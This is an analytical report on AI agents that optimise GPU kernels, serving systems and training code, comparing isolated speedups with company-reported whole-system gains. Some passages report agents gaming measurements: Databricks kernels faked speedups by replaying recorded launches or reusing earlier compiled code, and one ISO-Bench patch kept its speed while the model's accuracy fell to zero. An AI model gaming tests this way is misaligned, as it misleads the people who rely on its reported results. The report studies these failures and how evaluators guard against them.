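AMD's GEAK v4 also starts from a running service. According to AMD's *What is GEAK?* (2026), it profiles the server and first tries the changes that take the least effort, such as different settings or another library's version of a kernel. It then writes new kernels for the operations that still take the most time. To test a change, it alternates between the old and new versions on a warmed-up server, so that gradual changes in the machine's speed affect both equally.

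GEAK's ranking score multiplies time share by achievable speedup, which favours large shares too strongly (see the section on Amdahl's law). With Alibaba's weights, a 1.05× speedup in attention (36.1 × 1.05 = 37.9) would rank above a 2× speedup in 8-bit matrix multiplication (8.5 × 2 = 17), although the first would save 1.7% of the time and the second 4.25%.

AMD nevertheless reports some of the largest end-to-end gains for AI-optimised kernels. Each test had 64 requests running at once:

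| Model | Chip and serving system | Main bottleneck | Throughput gain | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, 8-bit | MI300X, SGLang | Matrix multiplication | 96% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, 8-bit | MI300X, SGLang | Matrix multiplication | 60% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 4-bit | MI355, vLLM | Attention | 47% and 108% | 32% and 52% |
| MiniMax-M3, 8-bit | MI355X, vLLM | Attention | 42% | 30% |
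| Kimi K2.6, 4-bit | MI300, SGLang | Mixture-of-experts layer | 25% | 20% |

The last column is calculated from the throughput gains. The improved parts must have taken at least the share of the original time shown there. AMD lists two figures for DeepSeek, apparently for two different replacement kernels.

The gains are so large because the old kernels were slow as well as heavily used. If matrix multiplication took 70% of the running time in Qwen3-14B, the new kernel must have been about 3.3× as fast to cut the total by 49%. GEAK's average speedup was only 1.33× on AMD's benchmark of kernels that dominate real services. That speedup would raise throughput by at most 33%, even if the kernel took all of the running time. The Qwen gains are therefore unusually large compared with AMD's benchmark results, unless much of the improvement came from changes to the server settings. AMD doesn't report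 the effects of the kernels and the settings separately.

For Qwen3.5-27B, GEAK replaced a Triton kernel with one based on CK, AMD's own kernel library. Part of the speedup may have come from choosing a better existing kernel, which an engineer could have done without an AI agent. Still, the gains on both Qwen models show that matrix multiplication is not always optimal.

AMD describes how GEAK changed two kernels for MiniMax-M3, a model whose attention selects blocks of 128 earlier tokens and ignores the rest. The old prefill kernel processed each block in one piece, which didn't suit the chip's matrix units, so GEAK split the blocks into smaller tiles. During decode, another kernel scores the blocks to determine which to select. This usually means multiplying a matrix by a single vector, and GEAK replaced the matrix units' instructions with ordinary multiplication and addition.

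With prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, throughput on eight GPUs rose from 1,183.8 to 1,683.3 tokens a second. The median wait for the first token fell from 1,896 to 937 milliseconds, and the median time for each later token fell from 51.4 to 36.2 milliseconds. The later tokens account for about 94% of the time saved per request because there are about 1,000 of them. That 94% isn't necessarily the decode kernel's share of the gain, because the server handles many requests together, and a faster prefill for one user can also shorten the pauses in another user's answer.

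AMD ran these tests itself and warns that the results apply only to the workloads it measured.

AI-written kernels can also speed up complete models on ordinary processors. In *KernelShift*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2026) had agents write kernels for Arm CPUs. On 26 kernels from llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on personal computers, the best agent's kernels averaged 1.95× the speed of the program's own. When agent-written kernels ran inside two complete language models, prefill was 1.3× to 1.6× as fast as with llama.cpp's kernels. These results come from separate tests, so they don't show how much of any one kernel's speedup carried over to a complete model.

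The speedup also depends on the baseline. On six kernels that Arm's engineers had tuned by hand, the best agent's code averaged 0.70× the speed of the engineers' code.

### Can agents improve a serving system directly?

Engineers often speed up a service by changing the code around the kernels. In *ISO-Bench*, Nangia, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do this too. They collected 54 past improvements to two serving systems, 39 to vLLM and 15 to SGLang. For each one, they gave an agent the code from before the change, a description of the bottleneck, and two hours to write its own improvement.

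The researchers then ran the original developers' benchmark on an H100 and compared the agent's version with the human one. They counted a result as a "hard success" if the agent's version was no more than 5% worse than the human's. A "true success" also required another language model to judge that the agent had changed the relevant code.

| Agent | vLLM, hard | vLLM, true | SGLang, hard | SGLang, true |
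|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.5) | 56.4% | 46.2% | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| Codex CLI (GPT-5) | 33.3% | 20.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| TRAE (Sonnet 4.5) | 33.3% | 28.2% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| TRAE (GPT-5) | 20.5% | 17.9% | 86.7% | 86.7% |

On vLLM, the agents usually found the right code to change but often failed to make the change work. TRAE with GPT-5 targeted the relevant code in 34 of the 39 tasks but succeeded in only seven. Results also depended on the software around the model. With the same Sonnet 4.5 model, Claude Code did better than TRAE on vLLM but much worse on SGLang.

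The success rates may be too high because of the 5% margin. If the human improvement made the service only 3% faster, an agent that changed nothing would still come within 5% of it. The second model should catch an empty patch, but it could pass one that edits the right code without making it faster. Many of the end-to-end gains from new kernels in *Kernel-Smith* were below 5%, so improvements this small could be common in this kind of benchmark. The agents' training data may also include some of the original improvements, because the code is public.

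Both models date from 2025, though, and newer ones would probably do better. The benchmark also leaves out changes that affect many files or need several GPUs, so it doesn't measure how agents handle larger redesigns.

One successful patch, by TRAE with Sonnet 4.5, raised throughput by 21% without a faster kernel. It moved some steps that rearrange data out of the code that calls FlashAttention, so the CPU had less work to do before the GPU could start.

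Nangia and colleagues also checked whether the models still gave correct answers after each hard success. All the true successes passed. But in one of the other hard successes, TRAE had fixed the dimensions of some data in the code for Bamba-9B, a language model that combines Mamba layers with attention. The patched model ran as fast as the human-optimised version, but its accuracy on the test questions fell from 32% to zero.

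## What whole-system gains have companies reported?

Google has published both an isolated speedup and an end-to-end gain for a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini, its main family of AI models. Novikov and colleagues report that a new tiling rule found by AlphaEvolve made the kernel 23% faster on average than it was with the rule Google's experts had designed, and that Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. The search took days, whereas Google's engineers used to spend months on such tuning.

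### How much of Gemini's training time did the kernel take?

The kernel's original share of the run time is the percentage of time saved in the whole run divided by the percentage saved in the kernel. If "23% faster" means a speedup of 1.23×, the kernel takes 18.7% less time, so its share was 1%/18.7%, or 5.3%. If it means 23% less time, the share was 1%/23%, or 4.3%.

Even a kernel that took no time would therefore have shortened Gemini's training by only 4 to 5%. Matrix multiplication as a whole normally takes far more of a large transformer's time than that, so other kernels, or code that Google's compiler generates, probably do most of Gemini's multiplications.

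The estimate is rough, partly because Google rounded the 1%. A true value anywhere between 0.5% and 1.5% would put the kernel's share of training time between 2% and 8%. The 23% also seems to be a plain average that counts every input shape equally, while the time saved depends mostly on the shapes that occur most often. For example, the kernel might handle two shapes, one of which takes 90% of its time. If the new rule saves 10% on the common shape and 36% on the rare one, the plain average is 23%, but the kernel saves only 12.6% of its time. It would then have to take up 7.9% of training time to produce the 1% saving. With the two savings swapped, the share would be 3.0%.

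Novikov and colleagues describe the 1% as "corresponding" to the kernel speedup but don't explain how they obtained it. They may have timed training with the old and new rules, or multiplied the kernel's saving by its known share of training time. A multiplied figure wouldn't confirm that the saving carried over to a real run, where the chips also spend time waiting for one another. Google does use the new rule in production.

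### Fitting more jobs on the same machines

Google got a gain of similar size without making any program faster. Its scheduler, Borg, assigns jobs to machines in the company's data centres. When a machine runs out of memory, its free processor cores become useless, because no further job fits. AlphaEvolve looked for a better rule for choosing among the machines that have room for a job. For a job that would use a fraction c of a machine's free processor capacity and a fraction m of its free memory, the rule it found gives the machine the score

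score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg prefers the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to 2 if c and m are equal and to more if they differ.

Suppose a job needs 10 cores and 20 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 20 cores and 40 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 20 cores and 200 gigabytes free, so c is still 0.5 but m is 0.1, and the score is −5.8. The job goes to A because its score is higher. On B, the job would have taken half of the free cores and a tenth of the free memory, making B more likely to run out of cores while most of its memory sat idle.

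Novikov and colleagues developed the rule in a simulator of Google's data centres, tested it on recent workloads that the search hadn't used, and then deployed it across the whole fleet. In measurements after the rollout, it recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Borg excludes machines without room for a job before the rule scores the rest, so a bad score can waste capacity but can't put the job on a machine that lacks room for it.

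The 0.7% applies to a much larger base than the 1% of Gemini's training time, and it is better documented because Google measured it in operation. But the rule is based only on processors and memory, so most of the recovered capacity is probably in ordinary servers rather than TPUs. Neither optimising kernels nor profiling any single program would have revealed this gain.

### Meta's advertising models

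Meta reports much larger gains than Google's 1%. Its KernelEvolve agents write kernels for the recommendation models that choose which advertisements people see. Single kernels run up to 17 times as fast as PyTorch versions. In its April 2026 post on *KernelEvolve*, Meta also reports whole-model gains of more than 60% in inference throughput for an ads model called Andromeda on NVIDIA GPUs, and more than 25% in training throughput for another ads model on MTIA, Meta's own chip.

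A 60% rise in throughput cuts the time per request by 37.5%, so the kernels that KernelEvolve replaced must have taken at least 37.5% of the time before. If Andromeda's addressable fraction were the 58.2% that Agarwal and colleagues found for DLRM inference, the new kernels would have to run 2.8× as fast as the old ones on average to produce Meta's gain. That is well above the median speedup of even the successful kernels in DLRM-Bench.

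Meta's baseline, the old version of Andromeda, already used torch.compile and the chip makers' libraries. But Meta's models contain many operations that those libraries don't cover, such as layers for combining features of a user and an advertisement, so the old version may still have spent much of its running time in code that no expert had tuned. Meta gives no baseline for the gain on MTIA. Since it is introducing four generations of the chip in two years, the older kernels may have had little tuning for the generation that ran them.

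Meta hasn't published the profiles before and after the change, so outsiders can't work out which kernels produced the 60%.

### When a slow kernel is worth having

A new kernel can also be valuable because the chip previously had none for that operation. If MTIA lacks a kernel for even one of the 200 or so operations that prepare an ads model's input data, an ordinary processor has to do that step. The few processors in the accelerator's own server don't have the spare capacity, so Meta may have to send the data through a separate group of machines first.

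Meta's paper on *KernelEvolve* shows what this detour costs for one production model:

| Part of the request | Median | Slowest 1% start at |
|---|---|---|
| Total, straight to the accelerator machines | 39 ms | 61 ms |
| Total, through separate processor machines | 58 ms | 97 ms |
| – call to the accelerator | 42 ms | 57 ms |
| – preparing the data | 4 ms | 16 ms |
| – remainder | 12 ms | 24 ms |

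The last row is the total for the detour minus the two rows above it. Meta attributes this time to the network and puts it at 10 to 20 milliseconds. The 24 in the last column is above that range, but subtraction is unreliable in that column because the slowest requests in one stage may not be the slowest in another. Ads models have to answer within 100 milliseconds, so the detour takes up a good part of that limit.

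In the faster arrangement, the computer that sends the request prepares the data, so the table doesn't include the case Meta wants most, in which everything runs on the accelerator. The table does show how much time a missing kernel can add when the work goes to another group of machines instead.

Suppose an expert could write the missing kernel to run in 1 millisecond, and an agent's version takes 3. A benchmark would score the agent's kernel at 0.33×, but in the service it would still save 10 to 20 milliseconds of network time, minus the time it takes to run. Amdahl's law doesn't describe this gain well, because the gain depends on which other kernels exist. If only 199 of 200 operations can run on the chip, the data still has to take the network detour, and adding the last kernel removes the whole detour.

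Agents are probably more useful on new chips than their speedups suggest. Meta tested KernelEvolve with 160 standard PyTorch operations on three types of chip and got correct kernels for all 480 combinations. An agent that produces hundreds of mediocre but correct kernels in a few days can let engineers run models on a new chip without waiting for specialists to write them.

### Two image models

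Baseten runs AI models for customers. Its *Agentic kernels in production* describes agents that profile a complete model, propose changes and test them inside the serving system. The agents worked on Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, which create pictures by removing noise from a random image in many steps. On NVIDIA B300 GPUs with SGLang, the median time per step fell 42.3% for the 8-bit version of Qwen-Image, from 245.6 to 141.8 milliseconds. For FLUX.2 the reduction was 15.2%.

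The Qwen-Image timings cover one step of noise removal, although Baseten calls these gains end-to-end. A customer also waits for the model to process the prompt and turn the result into a finished picture, so the gain on a whole request is probably a little smaller.

The savings for Qwen-Image break down as follows, as percentages of the original step:

| Change to Qwen-Image (8-bit) | Time saved |
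|---|---|
| Combine three matrix multiplications in attention and fuse the operations after them | 15.8% |
| Tune individual kernels | 7.6% |
| Stop converting the scaling factors of 8-bit numbers again and again | 7.3% |
| Move two separate additions into neighbouring kernels | 5.2% |
| Fuse normalisation with the conversion to 8 bits | 4.3% |
| Reuse results that two passes of the model have in common | 2.1% |

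Work on one kernel at a time contributed less than a fifth of the total gain. Most of the rest came from doing less work or moving less data, and an agent can find these savings only if it sees the whole model. For example, Qwen-Image runs twice at each step of noise removal, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty or negative one. Some calculations depend only on how far the noise removal has progressed, so the agents changed the code to reuse those results from the first pass in the second.

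The 7.6% saving from tuning individual kernels seems high given the speedups Baseten lists for them, 1.13× to 1.22×. A 1.22× speedup cuts a kernel's own time by 18%, so the tuned kernels would have had to take up at least 42% of the original step. For the 4-bit version of the model, where the same kind of tuning saved 13.4%, the share would have had to be at least 74%. The listed kernels do scaling, normalisation and number conversion, which seldom take up that much of a step. Either the tuning included changes that aren't on the list, or the new kernels also shortened the gaps between other operations.

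FLUX.2's kernels, by contrast, got much larger isolated speedups, from 1.24× to 4.6×, yet tuning all of them saved only 1.9% of the step in the 8-bit version and 2.8% in the 4-bit version. A larger saving, 2.3% or 4.0% depending on the number format, came from replacing slow operations in attention. SGLang already had a fused kernel for normalising and rotating attention inputs, but FLUX.2's data failed a memory-layout check in some layers, so the model ran slower separate operations instead. The agents' replacement for these was twice as fast. An engineer who noticed the failed check might have fixed the problem just as well.

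Baseten has since tried the same agents on language models, whose existing kernels it describes as much more mature. The best early result is 5.5% more tokens per second on MiniMax M3, or 5.2% less time per token.

### A video decoder that needed no new kernel

HeyGen, an AI video company, reports a 3.02× speedup for the decoder of Wan 2.2, an open video model. The decoder turns the model's compressed output into video frames. In *Auto-Optim*, Somov (2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, cut the decoding time on one H100 from 14.47 to 4.79 seconds.

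The starting point was eager PyTorch with 32-bit numbers, which few companies would use in a paid service. Switching to 16-bit numbers, usually a small change, cut the time to 8.42 seconds, a 1.72× speedup. The remaining work gave a further 1.76× speedup. Most engineers would also try torch.compile, which the agent used to reach 6.64 seconds. The final version is 1.39× as fast as that.

The agent achieved that last improvement by rewriting how the decoder stores intermediate results between frames, without writing any kernels by hand. The old storage code kept interrupting PyTorch's compiler, so it could fuse only short stretches of code. After the rewrite, PyTorch could compile a whole block at once.

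Somov intervened during the run, although HeyGen advertises the result as having "No human in the loop". The agent got stuck at 6.64 seconds and kept trying settings that changed the time by fractions of a percent. Somov then added a rule that improvements below 1% count as noise, and that after two of them the agent has to change the structure of the code. The large gain came a few experiments later. The whole run took 18 experiments, compared with 105 in an earlier effort where HeyGen's staff steered an agent to a similar speedup.

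The checks were fairly strict. The agent couldn't edit the test program, every version had to reproduce the original video within a tolerance, and a second agent repeated the measurement and got 4.758 seconds. HeyGen has also published the code, so outsiders can repeat the test. But Somov gives no speedup for generating a complete video, which also requires running a large transformer before the decoder. If decoding takes 20% of the total time, the 3.02× speedup cuts that total by 13%. The saving is larger at high resolutions, where decoding takes a larger share of the time.

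### Language-model services

*Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* reports only isolated speedups. Li, Khudia and Jin, of the data and AI company Databricks, used agents to write kernels for the Gated DeltaNet layers of Qwen 3.5 122B on B200 GPUs. The kernels ran 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best versions in vLLM. The AVO agent also found large speedups in these layers. If such kernels took 10% of the model's running time, speedups in this range would save 4% to 8% of the total.

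The one kernel whose development they describe step by step improved less. Its running time fell from 0.025 to 0.018 milliseconds, a 1.39× speedup, and the best speedup for any input size was 1.6×. The fastest version works for only one input size, so the service would need other kernels for other sizes.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tests gave false results. In one, a new kernel replayed a recorded batch of GPU launches while the old code launched each piece separately. In another, a kernel seemed faster than it was because it reused compiled code from an earlier attempt. They now time the old and new code in the same way, keep some tests hidden from the agents and flag speedups above about 100× as physically implausible.

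On 4 November 2026, Together AI, which sells access to open models, launched Together Compiler, a product based on the same idea. It uses agents to rewrite and fuse the kernels in a model's forward pass. Together AI's *Polymorphic Inference* describes the company's aim of continually retuning a service as models, chips and traffic change.

Together AI reports in *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them* that code written by AI agents ran Llama 3.2 1B on a B200 at 2,118 tokens a second, 28% faster than the 1,649 reached by megakernels its specialists had written by hand. Those megakernels are a strong baseline because each runs the model's whole forward pass as a single kernel, which removes the pauses between separate kernels. Llama 3.2 1B is very small, and launch overhead matters more in small models, so the gain may not carry over to models with hundreds of billions of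 weights.

*GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI* (Cross, 2026) reports a much larger gain claimed by Together AI, which says throughput per GPU on AMD's MI355X rose by up to 3.7×. Cross says the figure comes from the company's own benchmarks and that nobody has published an independent test. The article also doesn't name the code that the optimised version replaced. Engineers at Together AI have to approve every change before customers use it.

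### Doubling training speed at Klarna

In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported that Klarna, a payments company, had used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers. This is the largest gain in transformer training among the company reports, but one of the least documented, with no description of the hardware, the old code or the changes.

Google DeepMind adds that the quality of Klarna's model improved. A faster kernel that does the same calculation doesn't change a model's quality, apart from rounding effects. So AlphaEvolve probably also changed the model's design or training method, unless Klarna used some of the saved time for further training. Faster kernels may therefore account for little of the doubling.

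The same announcement includes a speedup of about 4× for Schrödinger, a chemistry software company, in both training and running models that predict the forces between atoms. A Schrödinger manager confirms the business value of faster predictions in the announcement, but again there is no baseline.

### The reports side by side

The table gives time saved in brackets where a company reported throughput or speed.

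| System and hardware | Baseline | Isolated gain | Whole gain | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novikov and colleagues, Gemini training, TPU | Experts' tiling rule | 23% | 1% less training time | Google |
| Novikov and colleagues, job scheduling | Google's previous rule | None | 0.7% of computing resources recovered | Google, after rollout |
| *KernelEvolve*, Andromeda inference, NVIDIA | torch.compile and vendor libraries | Not given for this model | Over 60% more throughput (37.5%) | Meta |
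| *KernelEvolve*, ads model training, MTIA | Not given | Not given for this model | Over 25% more throughput (20%) | Meta |
| Baseten, Qwen-Image, B300 | SGLang | 1.13× to 1.22× | 42.3% less time per step | Baseten |
| Baseten, FLUX.2, B300 | SGLang | 1.24× to 4.6× | 15.2% less time | Baseten |
| Baseten, MiniMax M3 | vLLM | Not given | 5.5% more tokens a second (5.2%) | Baseten |
| Somov, Wan 2.2 decoder, H100 | 32-bit eager PyTorch | 3.02× for the decoder | Not given | HeyGen, with a second agent; public code |
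| Li and colleagues, Qwen 3.5 122B, B200 | Best kernels in vLLM | 1.8× to 5.2× | Not given | Databricks |
| Together AI, Llama 3.2 1B, B200 | Hand-written megakernels | Not given | 28% more tokens a second (22%) | Together AI |
| Cross, on Together Compiler, MI355X | Not given | Not given | Up to 3.7× the tokens per GPU (73%) | Together AI |
| Novikov and colleagues, Klarna's transformer training | Not given | Not given | 2× (50%) | Not stated |
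| Novikov and colleagues, Schrödinger's force models | Not given | Not given | About 4× (75%) | Not stated |

Only the Gemini row gives both the gain for one changed kernel and the resulting gain for the whole job. The overall gain for Baseten's image models also comes from many changes other than the kernels whose speedups were reported separately. No independent party has verified any of these gains.

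### Why do the gains range from 1% to 3.7×?

Whole-system gains, like isolated speedups, seem to depend mainly on how well tuned the old code was. The best evidence comes from cases where one team used the same agents on different starting code. Baseten reported gains of 42.3% and 15.2% on image models but only about 5% on language models, which thousands of engineers have worked on. VibeServe's agents build a complete serving system for one model and chip. SyFI (2026), the University of Washington group behind VibeServe, reports that it only matched vLLM and SGLang on a common, heavily optimised setup but was 1.69 to 6.27 times as fast on unusual combinations of model, chip and workload.

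New models on AMD's chips start from especially slow code. vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026) reports that MiniMax M3 produced 109.1 tokens a second per MI355X on the day of its release, with 32 requests at once. Later versions of the software produced 342.4, which is 3.14× as many. With 128 requests at once, throughput rose 2.09×. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* records a rise of up to 19× in three months for another model on the same chip. These figures include all work on the software, whether by people or by agents.

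A company that measures its agents against release-day code can therefore claim improvements that would have arrived within months anyway. AMD's GEAK agents raised MiniMax M3's throughput by 42% on this chip, while Baseten's raised it by 5.5% on unnamed hardware, but AMD's agents aren't necessarily better. AMD's *GEAK Agent-Driven Optimization of the DeepSeekV4 MLA Kernel* reports 2.10× the throughput in another test, where the agents' first task was to move an attention operation from PyTorch to Triton.

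Differences in starting code can't explain all the variation in gains, because the companies also changed very different amounts of code. AlphaEvolve edited one function in one of Gemini's kernels. Together AI's agents may rewrite the entire forward pass, and Baseten's made changes throughout the model. If Google had let agents change all of Gemini's training code, it might have saved more than 1%. Gemini's result shows how little one good kernel change can achieve at a large AI developer, but it is a poor upper limit for what agents can do there.

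The whole-system gain also depends on how much of the total running time the replaced operation took. SemiAnalysis lists a new kernel for choosing experts among the changes for the MI355X. The kernel ran between 1.31× and 6.29× as fast as the old one, and total throughput rose by 1.9%. The operation must therefore have originally taken between 2% and 8% of the running time.

### What companies leave out

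Companies choose which results to publish, and most of the companies here sell chips, computing or the optimisation itself. Suppose a company tries its agents on 20 models. They find no saving on 15, save 5% on four and save 40% on one. The average saving is 3%, but a blog post about the best model would report 40%. Phrases such as "up to 3.7×" give only the top of a range. *Kernel-Smith* is an exception, as it gives both the median and the range for its SGLang kernel.

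Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, raised this problem soon after Google announced AlphaEvolve. His *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025) calls the efficiency gains impressive but says he can't evaluate them in depth because "not enough information is given". He also asks how much human work, computing and trial and error went into AlphaEvolve's results, including the failures. His main example is mathematics, where Google described the 13 problems on which AlphaEvolve improved the best known solution and left out more than 37 others. Google also hasn't said how many kernels or scheduling rules AlphaEvolve failed to improve.

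Selective reporting affects some of these figures more than others. Google measured its 0.7% across its whole fleet, so selective reporting can't make that figure false, though other attempts may have gained nothing. The 5.5% on language models and VibeServe's tie with vLLM are also more believable than most, since neither result is good publicity. For Klarna's doubling and Together AI's 3.7×, readers know neither the baseline nor how many other attempts there were, so those figures are of little use for predicting what another company would gain.

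## How much could this speed up AI training and chip design?

How much more than Gemini's 1% agents could save in a training run depends partly on how much of the chips' speed the run already uses. Engineers measure this with model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), where a FLOP is a single addition or multiplication:

MFU = (tokens per second × operations the model needs per token) / (the chip's peak operations per second)

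According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a transformer needs about six operations per weight for each token, plus some for attention. The forward pass takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, and the backward pass takes about twice as many operations. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) gives a total of 57.9 billion operations per token for a model with 8 billion weights and texts of 8,192 tokens. NVIDIA's GB200 can do 2.5 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second. A GPU that trained this model on 43,200 tokens a second would have an MFU of 100%, and at 17,300 tokens a second its MFU would be 40%.

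MFU counts only the operations the model requires. It therefore excludes the repeated work in the many runs that save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them in the backward pass. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a run on 256 GB200s whose reported MFU rose from 26% to 33% once the count included the repeated forward pass. The lower figure better reflects how fast training progresses.

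### How much do large training runs use?

Google popularised MFU in 2022 with PaLM, a language model that reached 46.2%. In 2024, Meta reported 38 to 43% for the largest Llama 3 model. Newer chips and models haven't raised these figures. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) reports 34.1 to 40.1% for five mixture-of-experts models on NVIDIA's B300 GPUs. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady training on the same type of GPU, and 18% when the average includes the slow steps after each restart.

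| Training run | Chips | MFU | Largest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 2022 | TPU v4 | 46.2% | 2.2× |
| Llama 3 405B, 2024 | H100 | 38–43% | 2.3–2.6× |
| Tao and colleagues, 2026 | B300 | 34.1–40.1% | 2.5–2.9× |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, steady training, 2026 | B300 | 21% | 4.8× |

The last column is 1/MFU. Software that leaves the computation unchanged can't raise MFU above 100%, so a run at 40% can become at most 2.5× as fast.

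Tao and colleagues got their figures from speed tests, not finished training runs. They assigned tokens to experts at random, which spreads the work evenly. In real training, some experts can get far more tokens than others, and the GPUs that hold the other experts may have to wait.

### Why the reachable gain is smaller

Matrix multiplications on an H100 or B200 usually reach only 80 to 85% of the chip's claimed peak. This lowers the maximum speedup for a training run at 40% of peak from 2.5× to about 2×, and several other losses lower it further.

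Memory-bound operations, such as normalisation and the optimiser step, take time but add almost nothing to MFU. Faster kernels can shorten these operations but not remove them. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that a GPU's utilisation reading can stay high while MFU drops during them, so a chip that looks fully busy may still be far from its peak.

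Chips also have to exchange data. The Hitchhiker's Guide puts this overhead at roughly 10 to 15% on 64 GPUs for a method that splits the model's weights among them. Exchanging data during computation can hide some of this time, but it can also slow the computation because both use the same chip. Tao and colleagues found that this slowdown can exceed the time hidden.

Pipeline idling arises when each group of chips holds only some of the model's layers. The last group has nothing to do until the first small batch reaches it, and the first group waits at the end. With p groups and m small batches, a simple pipeline is idle for

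(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

of the time. Four groups with nine small batches are idle for 25% of the time, and with 17 small batches for 15%. This is also the range the Guide gives for four groups. Cutting the work into more pieces reduces the idling, but smaller matrix multiplications use the chip less efficiently.

A shortage of memory can also slow training. When Tao and colleagues recalculated every layer's intermediate results instead of storing them, peak memory use fell by about a quarter and throughput by about a fifth. A kernel that saved enough memory to avoid the recalculation could therefore speed up training by about 1.25×.

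Other slowdowns have little to do with kernels. Without the slow steps after restarts, the Beam run would have been about 1.17× as fast. According to the Guide, placing a job on randomly chosen machines in a 512-GPU cluster can also congest the network, making the job two to three times slower.

If matrix multiplication reaches 80% of peak throughput, memory-bound operations still take 15% of the time, and communication and idling take another 10%, MFU reaches 60%. A run that started at 40% would then be 1.5× as fast. These figures are assumptions, but they show how much ordinary losses can reduce the theoretical 2.5× speedup.

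### What agents have gained on complete training code

In *ForgeTrain*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write entire training programs from scratch, each for one model and one type of chip. The agent first had to reproduce, bit for bit, the intermediate values, gradients and optimiser data of an established framework, such as Megatron-LM, which NVIDIA maintains. One version that matched exactly ran at about 80% of Megatron-LM's speed. The agent could then fuse and reorder operations, as long as training quality stayed the same.

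| Model | Chips | MFU, reference | MFU, agent's program | Throughput gain | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four dense models, 0.5 to 8 billion weights | 2 to 8 H100s | 42.4–48.7% | 46.1–51.2% | 4.7–9.1% | 4.5–8.3% |
| Mixture of experts, 16 billion weights | 8 H100s | 23.5% | 27.6% | 17.7% | 15% |
| Dense, 1 billion weights | 2 Ascend 910s | 40.2% | 46.4% | 15.5% | 13% |
| Dense, 130 million weights | 2 Ascend 910s | 23.0% | 30.6% | 33.2% | 25% |

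The gains are much smaller than the theoretical maximum. Megatron-LM's 48.7% utilisation leaves room for a 2.1× speedup on the largest dense model, but the agent achieved only 1.05×. Gains were larger where the reference code used the chip less efficiently. Many of the largest language models now use a mixture-of-experts design, so the 17.7% figure may be more relevant to them than the results for dense models.

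A separate test on 16 H100s measured the kernels' contribution. Megatron-LM reached 40.3% MFU on a model with 0.5 billion weights. The agent's program reached 41.66% with existing kernels for matrix multiplication and attention, and 44.13% with its own. The new kernels raised throughput by 5.9%, more than the 3.4% from all the earlier changes.

He and colleagues also profiled this program before replacing the kernels. Matrix multiplication and attention took 72.5% of the GPU's computing time. If everything else had taken no time, the program would have run at most 1.38× as fast, and its MFU would have risen to about 57%.

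These models are small, and the agents managed at most a few dozen chips. Among other improvements, the agents recorded a complete forward and backward pass as one CUDA graph. Tao and colleagues tried CUDA graphs on their much larger system, where layers are on different GPUs, and decided against them. A gain on two GPUs may therefore not carry over to thousands.

*RSIBench-Infra* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents eight hours to speed up complete workloads, starting from the official settings of widely used software. Of the 20 tasks, 16 involve running models and four involve further training after a model's initial training, such as reinforcement learning. The starting code for the training tasks ran at 36 to 68% of a calculated hardware limit, so reaching that limit would mean a speedup of 1.5× to 2.7×. The limit includes memory transfers and, in three of the tasks, the time for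 generating text, so it's a better measure here than MFU.

GPT-6 Astra achieved speedups of more than 1.10× on 16 of the 20 tasks, with a median of 1.33×. Wu and colleagues don't report separate speedups for training, and they ran each model only once per task. Their analysis suggests that some routine adjustments seldom help. Of seven submissions that changed how the software splits batches, only one was more than 10% faster.

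### Changing what the chip computes

The time a run takes is

time = total operations / (number of chips × peak rate × MFU)

Faster code for the same computation raises only MFU. A lower-precision number format raises the peak rate, while a different architecture or training method can reduce the number of operations. These changes can produce speedups beyond the 2.5× limit, but they can also make the model worse.

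NVIDIA's GPUs multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Tao and colleagues trained their largest model, with 1.2 trillion weights, partly in an 8-bit format, but calculated its 38.1% MFU from the 16-bit peak. Using the 8-bit peak, it would be about 19%. *Format-Aware Fusion* also uses the 16-bit peak to calculate MFU for 4-bit training. Calculated this way, MFU no longer measures how busy the chip is and could exceed 100%.

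Rounding errors are larger in these formats. To check their effect, Tao and colleagues continued training from a saved checkpoint in both 8-bit and 16-bit formats. The loss (the model's prediction error) and the size of the gradients were similar in both, but a difference could still build up over a full training run.

Changing a model's architecture can save far more arithmetic. The model with 1.2 trillion weights uses only 58.4 billion of them for each token, so a dense model of the same size would need about 20 times as many operations. MFU doesn't measure this saving, and can even fall when training gets faster. If a dense model trains at 42% MFU and a mixture-of-experts model needs a quarter as many operations per token but reaches only 21%, the mixture-of-experts model still processes twice as many tokens a second, though it may not learn as much from each one.

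Public speedruns deal with this by timing the whole run to a fixed level of quality, so making each step faster doesn't help if the model then needs too many more steps. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants train a small language model on eight H100s until its loss on unseen text falls to a set value. The record fell from 45 minutes in 2024 to less than three in 2025, a speedup of over 15×. Faster kernels helped, but participants also changed the optimiser and the architecture so that the model needed fewer tokens. Some of these changes may help less with a large model.

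Wu and colleagues used a quicker check for agents. In three of their four training tasks, the loss had to stay within 2% of the reference and the size of the gradient within 15% at every update, over 8 to 64 updates. Qwen3.8-Max made one fine-tuning job 1.25× as fast but failed the check, so the result counted as zero. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these short tests can't show how good a fully trained model would be.

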